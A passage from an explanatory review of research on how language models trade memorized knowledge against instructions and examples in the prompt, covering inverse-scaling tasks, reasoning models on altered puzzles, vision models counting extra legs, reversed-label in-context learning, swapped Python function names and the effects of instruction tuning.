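A memorized quotation gives much less help. To end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", a model needs to use the instruction, which it could do without knowing the proverb. Knowing the proverb might help it identify the word to avoid, but otherwise a stronger memory makes the instruction harder to follow. Accuracy can recover only if larger models get better at using the instruction faster than their memory of the quotation strengthens, and the distractor explanation gives no reason to expect that. PaLM's accuracy on Memo Trap did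 recover by 9 points between 62 and 540 billion parameters, but accuracy on Redefine, without an example, did not recover at any size tested.

The explanation also fits small models poorly, because it predicts that they guess. The smallest PaLM model scored 100% on Modus Tollens, a test of logical inference, and the next larger one scored 0%. A fixed preference for one answer is a more likely cause of these scores than either guessing or logical reasoning.

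### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models are chat models trained further to write long working before they answer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* describes tests of three such models from 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, on nine of the contest's tasks. The experimenters varied how much each model reasoned by combining phrases such as "think harder" with a token budget for Claude or a low, medium or high setting for the OpenAI models. The table shows how accuracy changed as reasoning lengthened.

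| Task | Claude Sonnet 4 | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Memo Trap | Fell once extended reasoning was on, then held steady | Rose | Rose |
| Redefine | Rose | About level | About level |

Extra computation at the time of answering usually helped a model follow an unusual instruction. Each column covers one model of fixed size, so these results can't show whether larger models do better or worse.

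Claude's drop on Memo Trap is the exception. It came when reasoning was switched on and did not grow as the reasoning got longer. The OpenAI models have no setting without reasoning, so the experiment could not have shown a similar drop in them. PaLM, by contrast, gained on Memo Trap from an example with worked reasoning at every size but the smallest, though it had that example of the task to imitate.

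The same researchers wrote 812 trivial questions that resemble famous puzzles. One mentions a room full of people and the chance that two of them share a birthday, as in the birthday paradox, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 became less accurate as their reasoning budgets grew. They often wrote first that the problem resembled a known paradox, then applied the paradox's complicated solution.

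Adding irrelevant mathematical text to these questions tended to make all the models more accurate, most clearly o3. This is surprising because the same kind of text lowered Opus 4's accuracy on plain counting questions from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as the model reasoned longer. The researchers think the extra text disguised the famous puzzle, so the models no longer applied its solution. This is fairly good evidence that recognizing the puzzle caused many of the errors, since irrelevant text shouldn't otherwise make a question easier.

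### Familiar problems with one condition changed

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, built a larger test from problems that were probably in models' training data. GPT-4o-mini generated five altered versions of each of 220 problems, 90 from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 130 hard ones from MATH500. o4-mini filtered out versions that were contradictory, unsolvable or too close to the original, and a person with mathematical training checked the rest. Only 34 AIME and 50 MATH500 versions passed. The test also includes 80 variations on ten classic puzzles, changed so that the answer is trivial.

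In one version of the Fibonacci rabbit puzzle, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model treated "permanently" as "temporarily" and produced the usual Fibonacci sequence. Another puzzle includes a statement that it is not a Tower of Hanoi problem, but a model treated the statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

Four of the tested models can run with or without long reasoning, so the two modes can be compared on the same model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers over 16 attempts at each question.

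| Model | AIME, reasoning off | On | MATH500, off | On | Puzzles, off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43.4 | 29.6 | 47.1 | 30.6 | 67.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 42.7 | 20.8 | 53.5 | 23.3 | 64.5 | 38.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.2 | 46.1 | 49.8 | 48.0 | 65.9 | 65.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.7 | 46.7 | 36.0 | 32.0 | 73.3 | 52.8 |

Reasoning lowered accuracy in every pair, though Gemini's drops were small and within the margins of error. The two Qwen3 models lost between 14 and 30 points.

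Jang and colleagues tested whether the models overlooked the changed condition or set it aside. They had GPT-4o-mini compare the first 15 paragraphs of each response with the correct solution and judge whether the response had taken the condition into account. On the puzzles, 84.2% of Qwen3-32B's responses did so without reasoning and 96.3% did with it, but accuracy fell by 30 points with reasoning. The model seems to have taken the condition into account at first and then dropped it. On the altered AIME problems, the share fell from 90.8% without reasoning to 76.8% with it, so some of the errors there may have begun with a misreading of the problem.

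They also measured whether each paragraph of working was closer in meaning to the altered problem's solution or the original's. Accuracy barely changed until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, then dropped sharply. When reasoning models answered wrongly, their working drifted further toward the original solution as it went on.

The maths scores need some caution, because the answer key is wrong for at least two of the six maths examples that Jang and colleagues print. One asks for all real solutions of (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2. The key lists x = 3 and x = −1, but x = −1 makes the denominator zero. For another problem, the key gives 1/36 as the smallest possible value of a fraction that can be as small as 1/84. Maths answers had to match the key exactly, so a model that correctly rejected −1 would have been marked wrong. If such errors are common, they could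 account for part of the gap between careful and hasty answers. They are less likely to explain the results on the puzzles, where the answers are simple and both Qwen3 models lost more than 26 points.

When Jang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens, its accuracy rose from 29.6% to 51.5% on the altered AIME problems but fell from 72.8% to 28.7% on the original ones. The reasoning that helps with a hard problem evidently did harm when an unusual condition had made the problem easier. Longer reasoning did not always hurt on this test, however. Moving o4-mini from low to medium effort raised its accuracy from 19.1% to 25.0% on the altered AIME problems and from 26.5% to 37.5% on the MATH500 ones.

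Warnings in the prompt helped somewhat. Jang and colleagues told Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typos and to follow the conditions as stated. Accuracy rose by 6 to 13 points on the altered AIME problems and by 1 to 10 points on the altered MATH500 problems, depending on the wording.

Performance showed no clear trend with model size. Without long reasoning, Qwen2.5 models solved 24.6% of the altered AIME problems at 1.5 billion parameters, 51.5% at 7 billion, 48.5% at 14 billion and 45.8% at 32 billion. The 7-billion model probably beat the smallest because it is better at mathematics, and the differences among the three larger models are smaller than the margins of error. With long reasoning, Qwen3-235B did worse than Qwen3-32B on both sets of maths problems and about the same on the puzzles, but the margins of error overlap.

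Jang and colleagues also compared reasoning versions of the Qwen2.5 models at the four sizes. Different groups trained these versions with different methods. The 14-billion-parameter version was trained to check other models' solutions, so its low scores are hard to interpret. The paper gives identical MATH500 figures for one 7-billion-parameter model and one 32-billion-parameter model, which looks like a copying error.

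### Dogs with five legs

A picture can also conflict with memory. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested models that accept images as well as text. They used an image generator to add a leg to pictures of 68 mammals, including dogs, and 23 birds. They checked by hand that the extra leg was clearly visible, then asked the models how many legs each animal had. Other images showed car and shoe logos, flags, chess positions and game boards with one element added, removed or replaced.

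All five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) identified the unaltered subjects and counted their features correctly every time. On the animals with an extra leg, their average accuracy was 2.1%, and 94% of the wrong answers were the usual number of legs. Across all seven kinds of image, accuracy averaged 17.1%, and the models gave the expected wrong answer 75.7% of the time.

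The question about legs, unlike the proverb in Memo Trap, gives no verbal cue for the usual answer, and its intended meaning is hardly in doubt. The visual information was also available. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of such models' image-processing component, and it identified altered animals' leg counts with 95% accuracy. The error seems to arise later, when the language model turns that information into an answer.

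Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17.1% to 38.1% and cut the rate of expected wrong answers by more than half, presumably because the subject became harder to recognize. Writing the subject's name on the image lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points. Both results suggest that the models relied on memory. But the models also did poorly on newly invented grids of dots or tally marks, which involved no memorized fact. They correctly counted the marks in the one cell that broke the pattern only 22.4% of the time. Some of the errors on familiar subjects may therefore come from a more general weakness at noticing small irregularities.

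Solved examples, which had helped PaLM so much, did not help here. When Vo and colleagues showed o4-mini pictures of animals with abnormal leg counts and the correct answers, it sometimes questioned whether the answers were right. Instructions to rely only on the image made little difference. On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as the number of reasoning tokens increased, then fell, while the models gave the memorized number less and less often. But the models chose how long to reason, so the longest responses may simply have been to the hardest images.

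Vo and colleagues found some inverse scaling in two families of open models, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, where the larger models tended to be less accurate and gave the expected wrong answer about 1.26 times as often as the smaller ones. The smaller models may know fewer of the subjects, so part of this difference could have the same cause as the rise in memorized book authors. Training also mattered. Two models trained to count, Molmo-72B and the far smaller Moondream-2B, averaged 36.0% accuracy, about twice the average of the five leading models.

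### Larger models that write too much

A decline in accuracy with model size doesn't always involve memorized knowledge. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 models, from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five standard tests of arithmetic, science, reading and common sense, none of which is a strong-prior task. On 115 of the problems, models with up to 10 billion parameters were more accurate than those with at least 70 billion.

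Hakim attributes the larger models' worse results to wordiness. Asking for short answers raised the accuracy of four larger models on these problems from 40.2% to 66.5%, while three small models lost about 3 points. The size of the original gap is hard to trust, because he selected problems on which the large models had done worse, and some of those must have been chance failures. Two of the four "large" models also had fewer than 70 billion parameters. Still, the gain from shorter answers is large enough to show that a model can do worse than a smaller one because of how it writes its answer, without a memorized answer interfering.

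### Whether the models had seen the tests

The organizers published the datasets for the winning tasks, and Wei and colleagues were already using the public release in 2022. Any model trained on web text since then could have been trained on the prompts and their correct answers. A model that had memorized a published Memo Trap item and its answer might write "heavy" from parametric knowledge and still be scored as following the instruction.

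Contamination can't explain PaLM's recovery, because Google had already trained PaLM when it described the model in April 2022, before the contest opened. It is a real possibility for Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini. All three scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, the task on which an 8-billion-parameter PaLM model had scored zero, and most came close to a perfect score on two other contest tasks. Better reasoning could also produce these scores, so high accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

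Hakim's checks show how hard it is to rule out contamination. He looked for identical responses across models, unusually uniform response lengths and suspiciously short wrong answers, and found few signs of memorization. But these checks could miss a model that had memorized only the final answer, because it could still vary the surrounding text. He also ran them only on his own five tests, not on the contest's tasks.

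The altered puzzles and pictures were new when researchers ran them in 2025, so the models could have learned the originals but not the changed versions. The models did much worse on these than on the contest's tasks. Inflated scores on the older tasks would explain the gap, but so, equally well, would the fact that the researchers designed the new tests to expose failures. The new items are now public too, so later models may have trained on them.

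New items of the same kind would be a better check, and they are easy to write. A tester could pair a proverb that the contest didn't use with a new last word, or give a familiar symbol a new value. If a model scores much lower on these than on the published items, it has probably learned some of the published answers.

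## Relabelled examples and ambiguous instructions

The strongest evidence against the idea that larger models are harder to redirect comes from prompts whose examples reverse familiar labels. In 2023, Google researchers found that large models mostly followed the reversed labels, while small ones kept to the words' ordinary meanings. Size helped much less reliably in other experiments, which used prompts that fit two different rules or programs in which two standard functions had swapped names.

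### Calling good reviews negative

Suppose a prompt lists several film reviews with their labels reversed, so that "A delight from start to finish" is labelled "negative" and "I wanted my money back" is labelled "positive". The last review, "Warm, funny and beautifully acted", has no label. It should be "negative" according to the rule in the examples, but "positive" according to the usual meaning of the words.

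In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues gave models prompts containing examples with reversed labels, and varied the share that were reversed. They used six public text datasets with two possible labels each, covering topics including sentiment, hate speech and duplicate questions. A prompt normally contained 16 examples of each class. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the reversed examples would get a low score.

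A model that guesses scores 50% against the true labels. One that ignores the examples and goes by the meaning of the labels keeps its usual score, perhaps 90%. If it instead follows the reversed rule perfectly, it scores 10%, because only its usual mistakes now match the true labels. An accuracy far below 50% is therefore a sign of skill, since to be wrong about 80% of reviews, a model has to recognize which ones are favourable and then give the opposite label.

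The accuracy of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label reversed. Reversing every answer would have lowered its accuracy to 9.7%, so the actual drop was about 84% of the drop from complete reversal. The accuracy of Google's PaLM base models fell as low as 31%. Small models hardly changed their answers, and their accuracy often stayed above 50% even when every label was reversed. OpenAI's original GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, fell only to about chance.

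PaLM shows the effect of size more clearly than OpenAI's models do, because its models have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters and the same training data. OpenAI has not published parameter counts for the InstructGPT family, which includes text-davinci-002, or for its Codex models, which it trained on code, so Jerry Wei and colleagues assumed that the models within each family were in increasing order of size.

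The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, davinci, does not fit well with the claim that the ability appears once a model is large enough. Jerry Wei and colleagues grouped it with the "small" models because it behaved like them, although it is nearly three times the size of the middle PaLM model. Grouping models by behaviour makes the conclusion about size partly circular. Davinci was also weaker at the tasks to begin with, which left less for flipped labels to reverse. On two of the six collections, it did no better than guessing even when the labels were correct.

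One collection, in which models sorted sentences into "subjective" and "objective", went against the pattern because every model, including the smallest, tended to follow the reversed labels. Jerry Wei and colleagues could not explain this. The reason may be that these two words are much rarer as labels than "positive" and "negative", so models associate them less firmly with particular kinds of sentence.

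### Labels with no meaning

A model could fail to follow reversed labels because it can't work out any rule from the examples, or because it works out the rule but still gives the label whose usual meaning fits the input. To tell these apart, Jerry Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with unrelated words, such as "Foo" for negative reviews and "Bar" for positive ones. The examples still define a rule, but the labels have no memorized meaning that conflicts with it.

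The comparison is most revealing for text-curie-001, a mid-sized InstructGPT model. With "Foo" and "Bar" as labels, it labelled 94% of film reviews correctly. With the reversed labels, it followed the examples on only about 20% of reviews, 74 points lower. So the model could learn a rule from 32 examples, but the meanings of "positive" and "negative" stopped it from following the reversed labels.

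The gap between the two tests was narrower for the smallest models, which often failed both, and for the largest, which could do both. Mid-sized models had learned to use examples, but not well enough to overcome a familiar label. This comparison is better evidence of how models weigh memory against the prompt than most false-fact experiments, because it removes the memorized association and leaves the rest of the prompt nearly unchanged.

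Larger models also gained more from each additional example when the labels were meaningless. On one dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, the 8- and 62-billion-parameter PaLM models were still close to guessing, while the 540-billion-parameter model did well. Small changes in layout also affected small models more. When Jerry Wei and colleagues replaced the headings "Input" and "Output" with words suited to the task, such as "Review" and "Sentiment", the smallest Codex model became less accurate on all three datasets they tried, while the largest was hardly affected. The word "Sentiment" may have led the small model to revert to the usual labels.

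### One sentence against 32 examples

PaLM's results on reversed labels seem to conflict with its results on Redefine, the contest task in which the prompt gives a familiar symbol a new meaning. The largest model did worst on Redefine. The difference must come from the prompts or the scoring rather than the training, since both experiments used PaLM base models.

The most obvious difference is the amount of evidence. Redefine states its new rule once, while the reversed-label prompts demonstrate theirs with 32 examples. A larger model could have a stronger prior and also learn more from each example. It would then be less likely than a small model to follow the new rule after one example, but more likely after 32. The table calculates this for two invented models. The small one starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the usual meaning, and each reversed example multiplies the odds of the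 new rule by 1.05. The large one starts at 99 to 1, and each example multiplies the odds of the new rule by 1.3.

| Reversed examples | Small model follows the new rule | Large model follows the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 8 | 14% | 8% |
| 16 | 20% | 40% |
| 32 | 35% | 98% |

Real models are less regular than this, and Bigelow and colleagues found that later examples have less effect. But the crossing doesn't depend on the exact numbers, and it fits the PaLM results fairly well, since one solved problem helped the largest model on Redefine and hurt the smallest.

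The reversed-label prompts also differ from Memo Trap in the answers they require. "Positive" and "negative" both appear many times in the reversed-label prompts, and the model only has to choose the opposite of its usual label. In Memo Trap, the prompt contains the start of a proverb, whose memorized ending is probably harder to override than an association between a label and a kind of review.

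Further training could contribute to the differences between models in other comparisons. The accuracy of Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, fell no lower than chance when every label was reversed. But text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned, and it reversed its answers more fully than PaLM did, so the effect must depend on the kind of training.

### Small models from 2024 and 2025

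Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the test on eight newer open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The paper concludes that models of this size cannot override the meaning of a label, mainly because the "semantic override rate" was exactly zero for every model and task.

That figure is zero by definition. An answer counts toward the rate only if it matches both the true label and the label implied by the reversed examples, and these are always different. Any model would score zero, even one that followed the reversed labels perfectly, so the rate provides no information about what the models did.

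The share of answers that match the reversed rule is more useful, and the table gives it for SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. This share is 100% minus the accuracy Krishna Kumar reports, because there are only two labels and the scoring excludes any other response. The last column shows how often each model gave the wrong label after eight correctly labelled examples.

| Model | 1 reversed example | 2 | 4 | 8 | Ordinary errors |
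|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 21.5% | 16.6% | 33.6% | 62.6% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13.4% | 23.6% | 31.4% | 52.6% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.9% | 28.3% | 32.0% | 44.2% | 9.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 12.7% | 13.0% | 19.3% | 39.1% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7% | 21.7% | 35.3% | 47.9% | 6.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 16.0% | 20.8% | 26.5% | 33.1% | 15.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 13.0% | 12.1% | 15.2% | 18.4% | 9.3% |
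| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 15.0% | 27.0% | 37.0% | 6.9% |

The paper's main text focuses on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which matched the reversed labels 52.6% of the time on SST-2 and 51.6% on IMDB, a collection of longer film reviews. Both results are close to chance, so the model had not adopted the new rule. But it would normally have labelled more than nine in ten of these texts correctly, and eight examples were enough to lower its accuracy to about chance. An average near 50% could also come from some prompts reversing nearly all the answers and others hardly any.

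Other results are harder to reconcile with the paper's title, which says that small models cannot flip their labels. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B reached 62.6%, which is above chance. When classifying comments as hate speech or not, even the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model gave the reversed label 64.1% of the time. Mistral reached 63.0% on IMDB, but its accuracy with correct labels also fell there, from 90.9% with four examples to 76.0% with eight. Krishna Kumar shortened prompts to 2,048 tokens by cutting from the beginning, so eight long reviews may have pushed the instruction out.

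Every model in the table followed the reversed labels more often with eight examples than with four. Krishna Kumar tested no more than eight, while Jerry Wei and colleagues used 32. Krishna Kumar's paper says Wei and colleagues found that GPT-3 could eventually adopt reversed labels, but they found that its performance fell only to chance.

Krishna Kumar's prompts also differed in keeping the ordinary instruction to classify each review as positive or negative, even when the examples reversed the labels. A model that called a good review positive was therefore following the instruction and disregarding the examples. This wasn't clearly a mistake, because a person given the same prompt might reasonably suspect that someone had mixed up the labels.

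The evidence for this conclusion is stronger on tasks with more than two labels. Krishna Kumar rotated the labels for four news topics, so that articles about world affairs, for example, were labelled "sports". These examples disrupted the usual answers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without teaching it the new rule. It gave the rotated label only 20.8% of the time, less than the 25% expected from guessing, while its accuracy on the original labels fell from 85.6% to 43.9%.

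The effect of reversing the labels shows no steady trend with size across the three Gemma models. On SST-2, it raised the share of reversed answers above the ordinary error rate by 17 points in the smallest model, 9 in the middle one and 30 in the largest. Three models are too few to conclude much from.

### Prompts that fit two rules

Reversed labels conflict with what the words usually mean, but a prompt can also be ambiguous without contradicting anything. Two properties of the model then matter. Its default reading is the rule it applies when several fit the prompt. Its resistance is how much more evidence it takes to switch the model to a different rule.

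Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, tested which rule a model follows when the examples in its prompt fit more than one. In one of their prompts, every review labelled 1 is a favourable film review and every review labelled 0 is an unfavourable restaurant review, so the labels could stand for sentiment or for subject. They then asked the model to label reviews on which the two rules disagree, such as a favourable restaurant review. If the model answers 1, it is going by sentiment, and if it answers 0, by subject. Neither answer is wrong, because both rules fit the examples, so the test measures which rule the model uses by default.

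This test used 1,200 cases for each pair of rules, with 16 examples in the prompt. The models were davinci, the largest GPT-3 base model, and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. Both followed sentiment much more often than almost every alternative, including the length of the review and its final punctuation mark.

Si and colleagues then tried four ways to get the models to follow the intended rule instead. They replaced half of the examples with ones that fit only the intended rule, changed the labels from numbers to meaningful words, added an instruction, or added an explanation to each example. An explanation might be that the review ends with an exclamation mark, so the answer is 1. The table shows how often each model then followed the intended rule.

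| Intended rule | Model | No help | Clearer examples | Label words | Instruction | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant | davinci | 43.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 22.4% | 74.2% |
| Film or restaurant | text-davinci-002 | 7.6% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 73.6% |
| Length | davinci | 1.6% | 64.8% | 69.3% | 2.2% | 37.9% |
| Length | text-davinci-002 | 1.4% | 23.9% | 72.3% | 18.9% | 57.4% |
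| Final punctuation | davinci | 1.7% | 26.9% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 31.4% |
| Final punctuation | text-davinci-002 | 0.9% | 2.0% | 3.4% | about 15% | 49.5% |

By default, text-davinci-002 went by sentiment in 92.4% of cases when the alternative was the subject of the review, and in 99.1% when it was punctuation. Although these defaults are similar in strength, eight clearer examples moved the model almost entirely to the subject of the review but had practically no effect when the intended rule was punctuation. Experiments that report only the default, even a strong one, therefore can't show how hard a model will be to steer.

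The punctuation result may have a cause other than resistance, though. Si and colleagues found that rules unrelated to meaning were generally hard to impose, and suggest that models have trouble recognizing some of these features. The 49.5% that text-davinci-002 reached with explanations is no better than guessing. A control like "Foo" and "Bar" could test this, for example a prompt in which all the reviews are favourable and only the punctuation varies. If the model failed at that too, its preference for sentiment would not be the obstacle.

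Training affected both the default and how strongly a model resisted changing it. When instructed to label reviews by subject, text-davinci-002 did so in nearly every case, but davinci did so less often than with no instruction. Examples worked better than instructions on davinci, the base model. The defaults also differed in a task where the labels could stand equally well for whether one sentence follows from another or for the kind of document the sentences came from. Davinci went by the kind of document in 88.5% of cases and text-davinci-002 in 34.1%. The two models differed in both pretraining data and later training, so either could be the cause. Si and colleagues left out smaller models, which often did no better than guessing on the harder tasks, so this experiment can't show whether size affects resistance.

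### When larger models missed the intended rule

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) compared models of different sizes. It used short sentences with two features each, such as "The duck is in the canyon", which mentions both an animal and an outdoor place. A model had to answer X or Y according to one of the two features. In the first test, the prompt gave two solved examples that were consistent with either feature, then a sentence for which the two features led to different answers. The instruction either named the relevant feature or replaced it with "category withheld".

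When they were not told which feature to look for, people and most models were right about half the time, as expected. The exception was a task in which the feature could be either a negation, such as "was not", or a proper name. People got the negation version right every time. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation stands out to people by default, though only 51 people took part across all six tasks.

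When the instruction named the feature, people were nearly perfect, and text-davinci-002 and its successor text-davinci-003 came close. All the other models did badly, including davinci (175 billion parameters), AI21's base model Jurassic-1 Jumbo (178 billion), and the smaller OpenAI models trained on human feedback. On this test, neither size nor feedback training was enough alone.

In the second test, the instruction always withheld the feature, and the models had up to 20 examples from which to work it out. The evidence builds up quickly. Each example after the first has an even chance of ruling out one of the two features, so the chance that both still fit after n examples is

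chance that the prompt is still ambiguous = (1/2)^(n−1)

That probability is about 6% after five examples and less than one in 500,000 after 20. An ideal reasoner would soon be almost certain, but every model and the average person fell well short of that. Text-davinci-002 was the best model and beat the human participants. Among the base models, the 6.7-billion-parameter curie reliably did better than the 175-billion-parameter davinci. Feedback training made curie worse and davinci much better.

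Davinci seems to have been bad at drawing a rule from examples. Firm memories can't explain its poor results, because X and Y have no usual meaning in connection with ducks or canyons. Jerry Wei and colleagues found the same weakness when they replaced meaningful labels with "Foo" and "Bar", which hurt davinci more than any smaller GPT-3 model on many of their tasks. Davinci may therefore fail to follow reversed labels because it uses the examples poorly, rather than because it strongly associates the labels with their usual meanings.

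Tamkin and colleagues corrected this weakness by training davinci further on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the six tasks. It then matched text-davinci-002 on the other two. Similar training on prompts with only one possible feature gave no improvement. Since so little training was enough, davinci was evidently large enough to work out the intended rule, but its original training had not taught it to do so.

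Another test was closer to office work. The prompt asked text-davinci-002 for commands to create online storage for people, and its two examples both involved Japanese names and servers in Japan. When the next person did not have a Japanese name, the model sometimes kept the servers in Japan and sometimes chose another region, apparently treating the name as a clue to the right location. It changed region far more often for white American names than for Indian or Greek ones. A user could easily have missed this default in a long command, but adding one example with a name from the same background as the new person's made the model's answers almost perfectly consistent.

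### Swapped names in Python

Tests that use programming languages leave much less room for dispute about the intended reading. In Python, the line "len, print = print, len" swaps the names of two standard functions, so any code below it that needs the length of a list must call "print". In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) put a swap of this kind before each of 1,000 functions from public code on GitHub. They then compared the probability a model assigned to the original code, which was now wrong, with the probability it assigned to the same code with the two names exchanged.

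Every model preferred the wrong version every time, so accuracy was zero at every size and could not fall further. The table instead shows the correlation between loss and model size on logarithmic scales. Loss rises as a model assigns less probability to the correct version, so a positive correlation means that larger models did worse.

| Model family | Correlation between size and loss |
|---|---|
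| GPT-3 | +0.97 |
| OPT | +0.94 |
| InstructGPT | +0.94 |
| CodeGen, several programming languages | +0.46 |
| CodeGen, further trained on Python | +0.10 |
| FLAN-T5 | +0.01 |
| Codex | −1.00 |

The three families at the top are general text models, and all of them preferred the wrong code more strongly as they grew. The models trained on code mostly showed no clear trend. Codex improved with size, but the comparison included only two Codex models, and two points always give a perfect correlation, positive or negative. The Python-trained CodeGen models did worse than the models they were built from, so more training on a language does not necessarily help a model handle an unusual change to it.

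As with Redefine, the prompt states the new rule once, while nearly every Python program in the training data follows the old one. The wrong version is also real code from repositories that at least 100 users had starred, so models may well have seen some of it during training. A larger model would be more likely to have memorized the exact text, so part of the trend could reflect memorization of particular programs rather than stronger reliance on the usual meaning of "print".

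Miceli-Barone and colleagues also tested chat models from early 2023. These models did not reveal their probabilities, so the researchers showed each one both versions and asked it to pick the correct one. Two Claude models from Anthropic chose correctly 10% to 18% of the time, with the larger one doing better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so less than 4% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the models were consistently choosing the version that looked like normal Python. In a few longer conversations, GPT-4 kept choosing it after hints about the swap.

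## What instruction training does to reliance on the prompt

Published comparisons of base models with their own instruction-tuned versions, which have the same number of parameters, show mixed effects. Tuning made some models rely more on the prompt, as one would expect, and others rely more on memory. In one family, tuning changed the rate of memorized answers by more than a nearly fivefold increase in size did.

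### Base models and their tuned versions

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied the internal components that handle knowledge conflicts, but it also measured behaviour in three pairs of base and tuned models. The researchers gave each Llama and Qwen model 764 false statements and each Gemma model 870, most of them about which sport an athlete plays. A terse prompt stated, for example, that Lionel Messi plays basketball, then began the same sentence again for the model to finish. A coherent prompt added invented evidence, such as a claim that the NBA had drafted him. The table shows how often each model followed the context.

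| Model | Terse, base | Terse, tuned | Coherent, base | Coherent, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Instruction tuning lowered the rate at which models followed the context in the terse prompts by 41 to 50 points. In Gemma, answers that matched neither candidate rose only from 0 to 48, so most of the answers that stopped following the context switched to the memorized fact. Pandere and colleagues consider this a reasonable response to an unsupported falsehood, but point out that the same model could reject a true update stated in a single sentence.

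The gap between base and tuned models nearly disappeared with the coherent passage, which they attribute to the passage presenting the false claim as credible evidence. However, their coherent prompts also repeat the false answer several times and end with an explicit question. Fouilhé and colleagues found that repetition and direct questions each increased context-following in some of the models they tested, so either change could explain part of the narrowing.

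Fouilhé and colleagues compared eleven pairs of models and found mixed results. Averaged over six kinds of fact, later training lowered the share of memorized answers by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and by 5.0 points in Ministral-3 Reasoning, a version built for long reasoning, but raised it by 20.9 points in Ministral-3 Instruct. The differences were larger for book authors at 8 billion parameters, where later training lowered the share by 59.8 points in Qwen3 and raised it by 61.6 points in Ministral-3 Instruct.

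Even with a coherent passage, some instruction-tuned models followed the prompt less often than their base models. All three Ministral-3 base models followed the passage 97% of the time, compared with 71% to 76% for the Instruct versions. Some of the Instruct models' other responses may have matched neither candidate answer, because a chat model can use up its ten tokens on an introductory phrase. In Qwen3, the tuned models stayed within 5 points of the base models.

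### Opposite results for Qwen

Instruction tuning made Qwen2.5 rely more on memory in one study and made Qwen3 rely less on it in the other. The two papers emphasize different measures, but that explains little of the disagreement, which remains when both are compared on context-following alone. Tuning raised context-following from 61% to 64% in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 pair and lowered it by 42 points in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 pair. The choice of measure does matter in the smallest Qwen3 pair, where tuning lowered both memorized answers and context-following because more answers matched neither the memorized answer nor the prompt's. Both studies let the models write up to ten tokens and searched the text for those two answers.

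The wording of the prompt is a more likely cause. Pandere and colleagues ended their terse prompts with an unfinished sentence, while Fouilhé and colleagues asked a direct question about capitals. The tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave far fewer memorized capitals than its base version when asked that question, but it gave them 71% of the time after an unfinished sentence. With that wording, tuning might have appeared to increase reliance on memory, but Fouilhé and colleagues don't state the base model's rate for it. They also don't make clear whether their prompts about the other five kinds of fact ended in a question or an unfinished sentence.

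The models are another possible cause. Qwen3 is from a later generation, and its further training also prepared it for long reasoning. The mix of facts differed too, because Pandere and colleagues kept only single-token answers, which removed all the book authors and company founders. Testing both generations of Qwen on the same facts, with both wordings, would show which of these differences matters.

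Neither study used a chat template, the markers that separate the user's message from a tuned model's answer. Leaving it out kept the text identical within each pair, but few people use chat models without one.

### A rise and then a fall during training

Comparing only the finished models misses what happens during tuning. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tested models after every 50 tuning steps. They tuned Llama 2, Pythia and Mistral models of about 7 billion parameters on three public instruction datasets: TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca. Their conflict tests included false biographies of 500 real people, 400 questions about passages describing invented events, and Memo Trap, the contest task of giving a familiar saying a new ending.

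Context-following rose early in instruction tuning and then fell. As Llama 2 was trained on TULU, the rate at which it followed the context rose from 30% to 60%, then dropped to around 35%. Its accuracy on Memo Trap rose from 40% to 70% before declining. Scores on standard tests of mathematics, knowledge, reading and reasoning kept improving long after the peak, so a developer who watched only those scores would have no reason to stop training.

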